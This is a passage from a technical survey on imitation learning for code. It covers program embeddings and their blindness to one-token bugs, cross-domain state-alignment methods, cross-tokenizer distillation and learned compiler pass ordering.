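| R | (1 2; 0 1) × (2 0; 0 1) | (2 2; 0 1) |

P and R have the same matrix and Q has a different one, as an expert who only runs tests would need. This encoding was easy to choose by hand, but Piech and colleagues train a network to find one that makes many programs approximately linear at once. Training reduces the errors in predicting the postcondition and in reconstructing the precondition from its encoding.

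Students on Code.org and in a Stanford course wrote the programs, which move an agent around a grid. On new runs, the matrices correctly predicted 95, 87 and 81 per cent of the variables for three assignments, compared with 58, 51 and 42 per cent for always predicting the most common outcome. Multiplying the matrices for a program's parts also worked fairly well. For programs made of two parts, this gave 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 94 per cent for a matrix learned for the whole program. With three parts, accuracy fell to 83 per cent. The students' programming language did not let them define variables, which makes the preconditions much simpler than in ordinary code.

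Piech and colleagues used these embeddings for a task close to imitation, in which a learner trained on 500 annotated examples reproduces a grader's comments on all submissions. Graders comment on style as well as function, but functionally equivalent programs have the same matrix even if their styles differ. They therefore gave the learner a matrix for every part of the syntax tree as well as for the whole program. On the hardest assignment, at 90 per cent precision, the learner found on average 44 per cent of the comments on function, 31 per cent on strategy and 8 per cent on style.

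The grader in this experiment was a script that used both the program and the series of steps each student had taken. The learner received only the program, so some of the missing comments may have depended on information it did not have.

**Execution traces** record the values of variables throughout a program's run. Starting from x = 3, the traces are 3, 4, 8 for P, 3, 6, 7 for Q and 3, 6, 8 for R. The last value separates Q from the other two, and the middle value separates P from R. An expert who only runs tests doesn't need the middle value, but the reviewer who wanted the code to "add one, then double" would.

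In *Dynamic Neural Program Embeddings for Program Repair*, Wang, Su and Singh (2017) fed traces of variables' values during execution to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The researchers trained the networks to identify the type of error in students' solutions to three exercises. They also inserted typical errors into correct programs to get enough data. Their best model kept a separate trace for each variable but linked the traces where one variable's value depended on another's.

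| Exercise | Best trace model | Tokens | Syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a chessboard | 99.3% | 16.8% | 16.2% |
| Count nested parentheses | 98.8% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| Generate binary digits | 99.2% | 21.2% | 20.9% |

Each exercise had between six and nine error types, so the token and syntax models did only slightly better than random guessing. They had apparently learned very little, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of traces over a well-trained text model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the text models struggled because many programs with different errors differed by only a few tokens.

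Traces also have drawbacks, because they require a program that can be run and inputs that reveal the relevant behaviour. *Learning Blended, Precise Semantic Program Embeddings* (Wang and Su, 2019) combined the values in a trace with the statements that produced them. For example, `i += i` and `i *= 2` look different, but the recorded values show that they have the same effect. The combined model was more accurate than an earlier model trained on values alone. It also needed only about a tenth as many runs, which covered 74 per cent fewer paths through each program.

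Running the code does not help if the method discards the values. Cleuziou and Flouvat run each program on a teacher's tests and record which lines execute. They then translate those lines into words from the syntax tree, replacing each constant with a general label. Finally, they train doc2vec on these words. Q and R would produce the same words, even though one fails the test.

### Learning from equivalent variants

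*Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (Jain, Jain and colleagues, 2020) presents ContraCode, which uses a compiler to produce pairs of programs that a network should treat alike. It applied random combinations of 11 transformations to 1.8 million JavaScript methods. The transformations include renaming variables, removing dead code and evaluating constant expressions in advance. All but one preserve what the program does.

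In *contrastive learning*, the network has to recognise a variant of the same program among many other programs. If q is the embedding of one variant, k⁺ that of another variant of the same program, and each k⁻ that of a different program, the loss is

−log [exp(q · k⁺/t) / (exp(q · k⁺/t) + Σ exp(q · k⁻/t))],

where t controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose the scaled similarity q · k/t is 2 for the matching variant, and 1 and 0 for two other programs. The matching variant then has a probability of 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. Raising its scaled similarity to 3 increases the probability to 0.84 and reduces the loss to 0.17. Training therefore pulls variants together and pushes other programs away.

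Renamed copies of P should have embeddings close to P's. But the listed transformations do not include the algebra that turns 2(x + 1) into 2x + 2, so the compiler would not produce R from P. If P and R were both in the data, the loss would push their embeddings apart even though the programs are equivalent. It would also push P away from Q, but only if Q were in the data. ContraCode compares each program with more than 100,000 others without searching for similar ones. Most of these are easy to distinguish from P, so training does little to make the network sensitive to a single wrong token.

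Jain and colleagues tested the embeddings on *clone detection*, here the task of deciding whether two programs solve the same problem. They collected 274 correct solutions to 33 problems and scored each pair by the cosine similarity of its embeddings, with no further training. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a random pair of clones scores higher than a random pair of non-clones. Guessing would give 50. In the other two columns, an attacker rewrote one program in each pair without changing its behaviour, choosing the most damaging of 4 or 16 rewrites.

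| Method | Original code | Worst of 4 rewrites | Worst of 16 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance between texts | 69.6 | 31.6 | 12.1 |
| Untrained Transformer | 72.3 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| Masked-token training | 74.0 | 25.8 | 4.5 |
| ContraCode | 75.7 | 65.0 | 58.3 |
| ContraCode with masked-token training | 79.4 | 37.8 | 10.1 |

On the original code, even an untrained network came within four points of ContraCode, so an ordinary clone-detection score can reflect the similarity of the texts more than what the network has learned. The gap was much larger on the rewritten code. Adding masked-token training gave the best result on the original code but removed most of the robustness to rewrites. *ContraBERT* (2023) likewise found that CodeBERT was vulnerable to such rewrites and that contrastive training on equivalent variants made it more robust.

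### Function and style in current models

Recent embedding models are much better at recognising what problem a program solves, but their performance varies widely. Sun and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2022 and 2025 on two search tasks. In the first, the model received a solution to a programming-contest problem and had to find solutions to the same problem in other languages. In the second, it had to find other programs by the same author. The table gives, for six of the models, the share of searches with at least one correct result in the top ten.

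| Model | Same problem | Same author |
|---|---|---|
| CodeR | 0.996 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.991 | 0.323 |
| Doubao-Large | 0.865 | 0.601 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.500 | 0.948 |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 0.142 | 0.973 |
| UniXcoder | 0.126 | 0.888 |

Across all 14 models, the two scores had a correlation of −0.932. Size alone does not explain this, since the two models with 8 billion weights are near opposite ends of the range. Within the Qwen3 family, though, larger models were better at finding the same problem and worse at finding the same author.

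An imitation learner usually trains a classifier on the vectors instead of relying on the distances between them. Sun and colleagues also trained small networks on the frozen embeddings to identify a program's author or type of algorithm. The correlation between success at identifying authors and success at identifying algorithms was then weaker, at −0.473. With CodeR's vectors, the small network identified the author of a C++ program among 50 candidates with an F1 score of 0.871. CodeR's vectors therefore contain a good deal of information about style, even though style has less influence on which vectors are closest.

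The study also used a language model to rewrite programs without changing their behavior, and checked each rewrite with 100 tests. Larger rewrites moved the embedding further in all 14 models, so none of them represents only what a program does.

### When one token is wrong

An embedding model can find solutions to a problem without being able to tell correct solutions from faulty ones. *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) tested this on 939 short Python tasks, each with a written description, a correct program and up to four faulty variants. Each variant contained one small error, such as a wrong comparison or swapped arguments. The researchers ran every program to confirm that the correct ones passed their tests and the faulty ones failed. Embedding models then ranked all 4,694 programs by their similarity to each description.

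The best model, Gemini Embedding 2, always ranked a correct program in the top ten, but ranked one first for only 33.1 per cent of the descriptions. Of its wrong first results, 99.4 per cent were faulty variants of the correct program. For a function that finds the lowest set bit of a number, three faulty variants ranked above the correct program.

Kapoor and Khan then removed some of the faulty variants. The last row of the table shows the score of a hypothetical model that always finds the right task but chooses at random between the correct program and its variants.

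| Correct program ranked first | No faulty variants | One | Two | Three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.993 | 0.678 | 0.507 | 0.402 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.976 | 0.613 | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.214 |
| Right task, random choice | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 |

Gemini's embeddings contain a little information about correctness, since they beat random choice. With all the variants present, Qwen's result is barely above chance.

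Across 23 embedding models, a faulty variant scored at least as high as the correct program in 44.3 per cent of comparisons. The type of error made little difference, with rates ranging from 39.3 per cent for missing edge-case checks to 48.0 per cent for wrong comparisons. Putting two to four errors into the same function changed the rate by less than two percentage points in the four models tested.

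An embedding can have a high retrieval score and still lack information needed to reproduce an expert's decisions. Suppose the hypothetical model's vectors record only which task a program belongs to. Its top ten results would always include a correct program, because each task has at most five programs. But a learner using these vectors could not tell which programs to submit. If each task had one correct program and four faulty ones, the learner's best policy would be to edit every program and submit none, which would disagree with the expert 20 per cent of the time.

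Kapoor and Khan do not know how often real searches involve such close variants. A learner that imitates programmers is likely to encounter them often, because each bug fix in a project's history provides two nearly identical versions of the code: the buggy one that the programmer changed and the fixed one that the programmer kept.

### How a small distance affects a learner

Other studies confirm that small changes barely move an embedding. In *Exploring Semantic Stability Across Reviews in the Linux Kernel* (2026), the average cosine similarity between embeddings before and after a single-line change was 0.994. It was still 0.982 for edits of more than 100 lines, against a baseline of 0.910. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) found that the similarity between functions with a security flaw and their repaired versions was typically 0.97 to 0.99.

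Changes that have no effect on behaviour can move an embedding much further. *CreativeBench* (2026) measured cosine distances with the embedding model CodeXEmbed. Renaming one variable moved the vector by only 0.0008, but lengthening a program's comments from 184 to 801 characters moved it by 0.0333, about 40 per cent of the average distance between different language models' solutions to the same task. Distances from different embedding models are not directly comparable, but a learner may have to detect a one-token error among larger, irrelevant changes.

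A small distance is not the same as aliasing. If P and Q have different vectors, however close, some function can assign them different actions, and the error floor for those two programs is zero. The difficulty lies in learning that function. Suppose a linear classifier computes a score w · v and turns it into a probability of submitting. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the scores can differ by at most

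‖w‖ √(2(1 − c)).

Moving the probability from 27 to 73 per cent requires a difference of 2 in the score, so at a similarity of 0.994 the weight vector w must have a length of at least 18. Weights that large also amplify irrelevant variation in the same direction, and common training methods penalise them. A linear classifier also cannot learn a general rule from errors that move the vectors in inconsistent directions, such as a wrong comparison that moves the vector one way in one program and another way in the next.

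### Fine-tuning the encoder on demonstrations

The learner can change the embedding model's original weights by *fine-tuning*, which continues the training on a new task. With behavioural cloning, fine-tuning adjusts the encoder f_θ and the policy together to raise the log-probability of the expert's actions. If the demonstrations pair P with "submit" and Q with "edit", this objective favours moving their vectors apart. It also allows the vectors of P and R to move closer together, since the same action is right for both. Even if the original embedding gave P and Q almost identical vectors, the encoder receives the full text of both programs and can learn to use the difference.

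Two results support this approach. *Condor* (2024) trains a model to separate correct from faulty code, using pairs chosen for their similar text. Its loss pushes correct and faulty programs for the same problem apart and pulls correct ones together. Kapoor and Khan cite work by Li and colleagues, who generated pairs of programs with similar text but different functions. Fine-tuning on these pairs made embedding models better at judging whether two programs do the same thing. Both studies used labels for correctness or function, not the decisions of an expert whose information differs from the learner's.

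A network may not learn to use relevant information even when its input contains it. The token models in Wang and colleagues' experiment received the full source code and trained directly on the error types, but still performed close to chance. Larger pretrained models may do better, but they would still need demonstrations that contrast similar programs. An archive of only finished code does not include the faulty versions that the programmer rejected.

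Fine-tuning cannot restore information that never reaches the encoder. If preprocessing replaces all numbers with the same symbol, no choice of weights can separate Q from R, just as no choice of n could. Information is also missing when the encoder receives only the first part of a long program, or when the expert's decision depended on another file or on a test result that the text does not determine. In these cases, the learner needs a different input or some other way to recover what the expert knew.

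## Methods for matching the expert's states to the learner's

Code has an advantage over most other subjects of imitation, because an archive can store the state itself, or most of it. If a project's history contains each version of a program and the decision that followed, an engineer can run the learner's feature map on every stored version and train on the pairs

(φ_L(s_i), a_i).

The archive doesn't have to include the features that the expert used, because designers can compute the learner's features from the archived code. A robot's designers can't do this with a video of a human arm, because the video lacks the readings that the robot's joint sensors would have given.

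### Recomputing features from stored code

Recomputing lets the engineer change φ_L without collecting new demonstrations. If programs P and Q have the same word counts, the engineer can switch to trigram counts or the full text and retrain on the same decisions. The engineer can often recompute some of the expert's features too, by building an old version of the code and running its tests. Adding the test results to the learner's input separates P from Q, but only if the learner can also run the tests when it acts.

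Recomputing features from the stored program cannot recover what the expert knew beyond the code. A programmer may have edited a file because of a customer's complaint or a crash in production, and neither can be computed from the program. Recomputing therefore removes the part of the error floor caused by a poor choice of φ_L, but not the part caused by missing context.

Recomputing is impossible if the archive contains only features. A log of AutoPhase's 56 instruction counts has the same entry for P and Q, and nobody can derive trigrams from it. Stored embeddings cause a similar problem when the model that produced them is no longer available, because nobody can then compute comparable vectors for new programs.

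Recomputation can also fail when the programs were saved but the environment they ran in has changed. An old version may need a library that is no longer available, or a newer compiler may produce a different intermediate representation. Lost test output is hard to replace if the tests depend on the network, the time or chance. Suppose a test fails at random 20 per cent of the time on a correct program, and the expert edited only when it failed. A fresh run is independent of the old one, so 20 per cent of the recomputed passes will be labelled "edit".

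A subtler error is to run the current tests on older versions of the code. Programmers often add a test after they discover a bug, so the recomputed result may reveal a fault that the expert could not have seen. The learner would then have more information in training than the expert had, and the expert would appear to have submitted failing programs for no reason.

When recomputing isn't possible, other methods need some other link between the expert's view and the learner's.

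| Approach | What links the two views | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting with rejection | Some moments recorded in both views | Atari games, simulated robots |
| Alignment through proxy tasks | Both agents' demonstrations of the same simpler tasks | Simulated robots |
| Mutual information | Regularities in how states follow one another | Simulated robots, a block-pushing game |
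| Optimal transport | Distances between states within each view | A maze, simulated robots |
| State-conditional alignment | Observations labelled with the true state | A driving simulator |
| Feature teaching | The true reward weights | Grid worlds |
| Distillation across tokenizers | The text itself | Language models |

Only the last approach works directly on text such as code. The examples below that apply the others to programs are illustrations, not experiments.

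### When some moments have both descriptions

Cai and colleagues assume that the demonstrations contain only the expert's features, but that the learner can obtain those features during training by using extra resources. For code, this could mean running a slow test suite on some of the learner's programs. Their method, importance weighting with rejection (IWRE), has four steps.

1. An auxiliary policy that uses the expert's features acts in the environment. It may be a mediocre policy. The system records its behaviour in both the expert's features and the learner's.
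2. A classifier D₁, which sees the expert's features, learns to tell the auxiliary policy's state-action pairs from the expert's.
3. The learner trains in the style of GAIL, but on its own features. The auxiliary policy's data stand in for the missing expert data, with more weight on the pairs that resemble the expert's.
4. When the learner reaches a situation that looks expert-like but lies outside the auxiliary data, the system requests the expert's features for that moment and uses D₁ to check.

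The weights in step 3 correct what the paper calls dynamics mismatch, which means that the auxiliary policy and the expert reach the same situations at different rates. If D₁(x) is the estimated probability that a pair x came from the auxiliary policy, the weight is

α(x) = (1 − D₁(x)) / D₁(x),

which estimates how many times more common x is in the expert's data. For example, if a pair makes up 6 per cent of the expert's data and 2 per cent of the auxiliary policy's, D₁ should be 0.25 and the weight is 3. Without weights, the learner would imitate the auxiliary policy, including its mistakes.

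Weights cannot correct support mismatch, where the expert reaches situations that the auxiliary policy never reaches. In those situations the ratio is infinite, and there is no example in the learner's features to weight. Step 4 addresses this by training a rejection model to identify the expert-like situations that the auxiliary data already cover, so that the system uses its requests for the others.

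Cai and colleagues tested IWRE on three Atari games, where the demonstrations came from the screen and the learner read 128 bytes of memory, and on five simulated-robot tasks. IWRE did best on six of the eight tasks. On Reacher, a robot-arm task, it roughly matched Learning by Cheating, a method with unlimited access to the expert's features. On the Atari games, it even beat a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that used the same memory and received the true rewards. Without its requests, IWRE did about as well as importance weighting alone in most of the robot tasks, and importance weighting alone hardly improved on the auxiliary policy.

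The theory behind the method assumes that both feature maps are one-to-one. The robot experiments did not strictly satisfy this assumption, since the expert received a random half of the measurements and the learner the other half. But reinforcement learning worked about equally well with either half, so each probably contained enough information to choose good actions. The method apparently still works when the features lose some information, as long as the task doesn't depend on it.

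Bag-of-words features break the assumption in a way that matters, because two different programs, P and Q, can have the same word counts. Suppose the learner submits P and Q equally often and requests a test result each time. D₁ should classify submitting P as expert-like and submitting Q as not expert-like. The learner's classifier receives the same word counts and the same action in both cases, so it can only average D₁'s two outputs. Requesting more test results during training won't help if the learner can't observe those results, or anything that predicts them, when it acts.

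### Alignment through proxy tasks

A proxy task is a simpler task that both agents can already perform. In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019) learn a correspondence from both agents' demonstrations of such tasks, then apply it to a new task that only the expert has demonstrated. The demonstrations need not be synchronised, so no one has to pair the expert's states with the learner's.

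The method learns a function f from the learner's states to the expert's and a function g from the expert's actions to the learner's. Together with the expert's policy π_E, they give the learner a policy

π_L(s) = g(π_E(f(s))).

The learner translates its state, looks up what the expert would do, and translates the action back. Training minimises

−J(π_L) + λ · d(translated transitions, expert's transitions),

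where J is the learner's performance on the proxy tasks, d measures the difference between two distributions, and a transition consists of a state, an action and the next state. In practice, Kim and colleagues replace J with agreement with the learner's own proxy demonstrations and estimate d with a discriminator, as in GAIL.

This policy is provably optimal if f and g preserve which actions are optimal and where those actions lead. Because f may map several of the learner's states to one of the expert's, the learner's features can include more detail than it needs, but they can't leave out detail it does need. For example, P and Q have the same word counts, and f can't map those counts to both "pass" and "fail".

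On three pairs of simulated machines whose correct matching was known, the learned state maps had average errors of 0.057, 0.178 and 0.092. The best competing method for each pair had errors of 0.72, 1.62 and 5.12. Several of the competing methods relied on synchronising the demonstrations automatically, which is hard when some last twice as long as others.

A wrong matching can satisfy the objective if there are too few proxy tasks. Suppose every proxy task asks for 2x + 2 and uses only programs P and Q. The rule "a program passes if it adds before it multiplies" then fits every demonstration. If the new task asks for 2x + 1, the rule gets both programs wrong, because Q now passes and P fails. A proxy task that asked for 2x + 1 would have excluded the rule. More generally, Kim and colleagues note that each additional task can only shrink the set of matchings that fit all the tasks.

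Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations*, use proxy tasks without needing the expert's actions. They learn a map ψ from the expert's states to the learner's and a map φ in the opposite direction. A discriminator encourages translated transitions to resemble real ones, and a *cycle-consistency* loss penalises states that change when translated there and back:

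‖φ(ψ(s_E)) − s_E‖² + ‖ψ(φ(s_L)) − s_L‖².

Neither condition guarantees the right matching. In a long programming session, "pass" and "fail" may be about equally common, with about as many changes in one direction as in the other. A map that swaps them would then produce transitions with nearly the right frequencies. If the return map swaps them back, the cycle-consistency loss is zero, but the learner would submit every faulty program.

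Raychaudhuri and colleagues reduce this risk by also matching how close each state is to the end of its task. A state k steps from the end gets the value γ^k, and translation should preserve that value. If programming sessions end when the tests pass, passing states have higher values on average than failing ones, which makes the swap detectable. The signal would be weak in long sessions with many similar states.

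After learning the maps, the method translates the expert's demonstrations of the new task, infers the missing actions with a model trained on the learner's random exploration, and then applies behavioural cloning. On six simulated-robot problems, the learner earned between 78 and 100 per cent of the expert's reward, while the best competing method on each problem earned between 30 and 86 per cent. Without the term for position in the task, the learner earned between 36 and 84 per cent.

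For code, the method would need demonstrations from a learner that already performs related tasks. This might be realistic for a coding agent that handles small repairs and now has to learn larger ones, but the method would not help a learner that starts from nothing.

### Alignment without proxy tasks

Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022), in *Learn what matters*, start with the expert's demonstrations alone and try to discard features that don't matter to the task. They collect real transitions (s, s′) and make false ones by pairing states at random from the same demonstrations. A label Y records whether a pair is real. They then choose the description f that maximises

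I((f(s), f(s′)); Y),

the information that two described states give about whether one really followed the other. In practice, they score each feature separately and keep those with the highest scores. For walking robots, the top features were the horizontal position and height of the torso, which were also what the expert's reward depended on.

The method then trains the learner's policy together with a map from the learner's states to the selected features, so that a discriminator can't distinguish the learner's transitions from the expert's. In tests with three simulated robots, two covered about half the distance they covered when trained on their true rewards. The third, a two-legged model called HalfCheetah, covered about 13 per cent.

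The number of selected features affected what the learner copied. With three features, the robots lay on the floor and pushed themselves forward. With more, they moved more like the expert but usually covered less distance. Choosing the number of features is similar to deciding whether a learner's programs only need to pass or should also reproduce a reviewer's taste.

This objective can reward features unrelated to the expert's decisions. Suppose a program goes through 100 versions, each with a version number one higher than the last. The numbers in a real pair always differ by one, while those in a random pair do so about 1 per cent of the time. The version number therefore carries about 0.96 of the possible 1 bit about Y, even if no programmer ever looked at it. A test result that switches irregularly between pass and fail could score close to zero.

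The map can also be wrong even when the features are well chosen. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that a sufficiently flexible map can turn any distribution into any other, so a learner could match the expert's distribution while behaving quite differently. To guard against this, they use the same map at every time step and compare pairs of successive states, which worked much better than comparing single states. They still describe the problem as under-defined and say the learner may learn incorrect policies.

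Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, avoid learning a map at all. Their method compares distances within the expert's data to distances within the learner's. It looks for the matching u that minimises

Σ |d_E(x, x′) − d_L(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′),

where x and x′ are state-action pairs of the expert, y and y′ are those of the learner, and u(x, y) is the weight with which x and y are matched. The minimum is the square of the *Gromov–Wasserstein distance*. It is zero when some matching preserves all distances, and the learner trains to make it small.

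The method needs only one demonstration. A learner described by 7 numbers learned to balance a pole on a cart from an expert pendulum described by 4. In a harder test, a two-legged walker described by 30 numbers learned from a running cheetah described by 23. The walker learned to run forwards or backwards, depending on the random seed. Both solutions fit because reversing every movement leaves the distances unchanged. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, when the two environments have the same structure, the method finds an optimal policy only up to such distance-preserving changes. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried the method on their robots and found its results highly random.

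Distances between programs can be misleading. Suppose the expert's distance between two programs is 0 if they have the same test result and 1 otherwise. The learner's distance is the number of trigrams in one program that are missing from the other, divided by 3 so that the largest distance is 1.

| Pair | Expert's distance | Learner's distance |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 1/3 |
| Q and R | 1 | 2/3 |
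| P and R | 0 | 1 |

If we ignore actions and count each pair once, the correct matching has an objective value of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + 1², or about 1.56. A matching that treats P and Q as the two passing programs and R as the failing one has a value of only about 0.22. The matching with the lowest value is therefore wrong, and more computation would only find it more reliably. The same can happen when embeddings place a faulty program closer to a correct one than they place two equivalent programs to each other.

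### Alignment when the states have labels

If both sets of observations come with a record of the true state, an algorithm can compare them state by state instead of as whole distributions. *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (Liu and Cao, 2025) applies this idea to driving. An expert is available in one simulated environment, the source. The learner must also drive in another, the target, where the track has the same shape but looks very different. The learner has only a small set of images from the target, labelled with the car's state but not with an expert's actions.

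An encoder turns each image into a vector l. The alignment loss L measures how much the distribution of l differs between the environments when the car is in the same state, averaged over states. Liu and Cao bound the imitation loss in the target by

J_target ≤ J_source + α √[ (2γ/(1 − γ)) · (L + σ) ].

Here α is the largest possible loss on a single action, γ is the discount factor, and σ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the raw images in the two environments. Training can reduce J_source and L, but σ is fixed.

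The constant makes the bound weak when the expert's and learner's observations differ. With γ = 0.99 and perfect alignment (L = 0), the added term reaches α when σ is only about 0.005, and the bound then allows the worst possible loss. The proof's steps support a tighter bound, in which γ multiplies only the part with L, but even that allows the worst possible loss once σ reaches 0.5. If the expert sees test results and the learner sees source text, σ is infinite, because neither kind of observation occurs in the other's view.

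But Liu and Cao also prove that perfect alignment makes the two losses equal, whatever the raw observations look like. The weakness is therefore in the bound for imperfect alignment, and it doesn't show that aligning dissimilar observations must fail.

The algorithm trains a discriminator on pairs of a vector and a state, and trains the encoder to make pairs from the two environments indistinguishable to the discriminator. With as few as 256 images from the target environment, the learner drove about as far as one trained there using DAgger with unrestricted access to the expert. In another test, the learner raced at high speed in the target environment, although its images of that environment came from a slow, cautious controller.

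With state labels, the algorithm never compares a passing program with a failing one, so it cannot make the swap that makes cycle-consistency fail. For code, the source and target could be two presentations of the same program, such as the original and a reformatted copy. An engineer who has both presentations of every program can usually recompute the learner's features directly, so the method is more useful when target examples are scarce or the expert's decisions exist for only one presentation.

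### Giving the learner better features

A teacher on the expert's side can add features to the learner's description of states, instead of matching two fixed descriptions. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* proposes an algorithm, TRGREEDY, that chooses which features to add. In each round, the teacher adds the feature that most reduces the teaching risk, which is the share of the true reward that the learner cannot see. The learner then uses its enlarged description to train again to match the expert's feature expectations.

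If the reward for a program puts weight 0.8 on passing its tests and 0.6 on speed, TRGREEDY would show the learner the test results before the speed. Showing only the sum of the two features would leave a risk of about 0.14, which is lower than showing either feature alone.

If the teacher could add any feature, it would add the true reward and immediately reduce the risk to zero. The paper therefore assumes that the teacher can only offer features from a fixed list, as when an engineer has a limited choice of sensors.

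The researchers ran 100 experiments on 20-by-20 grids with 70 randomly generated features to choose from. TRGREEDY clearly beat a teacher that chose features at random. Another teacher simulated the learner's training with each remaining feature in turn and picked the one that gave the best performance. It did slightly better than TRGREEDY, but it took far longer and had to know the learner's training algorithm. On smaller grids with a few large rewards and obstacles, TRGREEDY usually chose the features for those cells first.

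TRGREEDY requires the true reward weights and the features the learner already observes, and an archive of past commits provides neither. A team building a coding agent has a better chance of applying the idea informally, because it knows which inputs the agent receives and can estimate how much test results, profiles or issue reports matter to its reviewers.

### Models that split code into different tokens

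With language models, the state can be the same while the descriptions differ in form. In *distillation*, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities for the next token, not just the token that the teacher chose. The usual loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. This loss requires both models to have the same vocabulary, as *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) points out, but models from different families usually have different vocabularies.

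*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) treats tokenization as a one-to-one function of the text, so joining the tokens restores the original, which is not possible with word counts. The learner's features can then be recomputed exactly by decoding the expert's tokens into text and splitting it again with the learner's tokenizer. (Real tokenizers sometimes make small irreversible changes, such as standardising Unicode characters.) The difficulty is in comparing the expert's probabilities with the learner's.

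Take the string `x+=10;` and suppose that the two models split it as follows.

| Text | Teacher's tokens | Student's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | `x` | `x` |
| `+=` | `+=` | `+` and `=` |
| `10` | `10` | `1` and `0` |
| `;` | `;` | `;` |

In the code `x+=10;`, the teacher's third token is `10` and the student's is `=`, so comparing tokens by position would compare predictions made after different text. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) instead uses the token boundaries that both models share, which here are the start and the points after `x`, `+=`, `10` and `;`. At each of these points, both models have read the same text, so their states correspond without a learned map.

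The teacher's and student's vocabularies still differ, so the byte-prefix method assigns each teacher token to the longest student token that it starts with. Suppose the student has only single digits, and the teacher gives these probabilities to the next token after `x+=`: `10` 0.5, `12` 0.2, `1` 0.1 and `2` 0.2. Then `10`, `12` and `1` all count towards `1`, and the student's target is 0.8 for `1` and 0.2 for `2`.

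This target doesn't specify what the student should write after `1`, because the teacher has no token boundary between the two digits. If the teacher always writes 10 as one token, we can calculate the probability that `0` comes next from the teacher's probabilities. Text beginning with `1` has a total probability of 0.8 and `10` has a probability of 0.5, so the result is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) shows how to compute such values exactly when the student's vocabulary is a subset of the teacher's. For other vocabularies, it gives an exact method and a faster approximation. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) uses an approximation, as its title indicates.

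Another solution is to compare whole stretches of text. *CSD* (2026) pairs groups of tokens that cover the same characters and compares the probabilities of outcomes that both models can express. If the student gives `1` a probability of 0.8 and then `0` a probability of 0.5, its probability for `10` is 0.4, compared with the teacher's 0.5. The remaining probability, 0.6 for the student and 0.5 for the teacher, goes into a residual category so each model's probabilities still add up to 1.

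The strictest option compares student and teacher only where one student token matches one teacher token, as one objective in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does. This avoids doubtful comparisons, but in `x+=10;` it leaves only `x` and `;`. The student would get no guidance on the operator or the number, which separate correct programs from faulty ones in the example of P, Q and R.

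Looser matching has its own problem, which *ACTD* (2026) calls "projection noise". When the translation between vocabularies puts probability on student tokens outside the teacher's most likely choices, the student learns preferences that the teacher didn't have. Byte-level distillation avoids this translation by having both models predict bytes, which are the same for every model.

These methods all compare the models' outputs. *X-Token* (2026), which also compares outputs, contrasts this approach with aligning the models' internal vectors. Its method had the highest average accuracy of those tested in each of four teacher–student pairings, with students from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families.

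If the teacher's probabilities aren't available, developers can still split the teacher's finished text into the student's tokens and train the student to imitate it, as they do with coding agents trained on another model's traces. Either way, a shared token boundary guarantees only that both models have processed the same answer text so far. If the teacher's prompt also contained an error message that the student never receives, the two models' predictions depend on different information even though the positions line up.

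## Experiments that imitate experts working on code

The clearest experiments involve compilers, because it is easy to list the information available to the expert and to the learner. The expert is a search program that tries many sequences of compiler passes on a piece of code, measures each result and keeps the best. The learner has to choose a sequence using a description of the code and few or no measurements.

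### Choosing compiler passes

In *Learning Compiler Pass Orders using Coreset and Normalized Value Prediction*, Liang, Stone and colleagues (2023) tried to shrink programs compiled with LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. They counted the instructions in each program's intermediate representation (IR) and compared that count with the one produced by -Oz, LLVM's standard setting for small code. The 124 available passes can form about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 45 passes, so they first narrowed the choice to 50 sequences.

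To do this, they tried 200 random sequences on each of 17,500 training programs and kept the best one for each program as a candidate. They then measured how well the candidates worked on other programs. Let r_ij be the result of candidate j on program i, scaled so that each program's best candidate scores 1. A greedy algorithm builds a set S by repeatedly adding the candidate that most increases

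Σ_i max_{j in S} r_ij.

Only the best sequence in S counts for each program, so a new sequence adds little if it helps the same programs as an earlier one. The final 50 sequences average 12.5 passes.

For a new program, the expert runs all 50 sequences, 625 passes in total, and picks the best one. The learner receives the program before optimisation, either as AutoPhase's 56 counts or as a ProGraML graph, which a graph neural network processes.

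Liang and colleagues trained learners on two kinds of target. For cloning, the label is the winning sequence, and if several sequences tie, the shortest one. *Value prediction* instead uses the results of all 50 sequences. It turns a program's results r_j into target probabilities

v_j = exp(r_j/T) / Σ_k exp(r_k/T),

where a smaller T favours the best sequences more strongly. Training then adjusts the learner's own probabilities a_j to minimise −Σ_j v_j log a_j. (The paper prints v and a the other way round, but only this version fits its description of the loss.)

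Suppose three sequences have results of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04, and T is 0.02. The cloning label puts all its weight on one of the two best sequences, so a learner that prefers the other gets a high loss for an equally good choice. The value targets are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. They include how close the alternatives came, which a list of state-action pairs leaves out.

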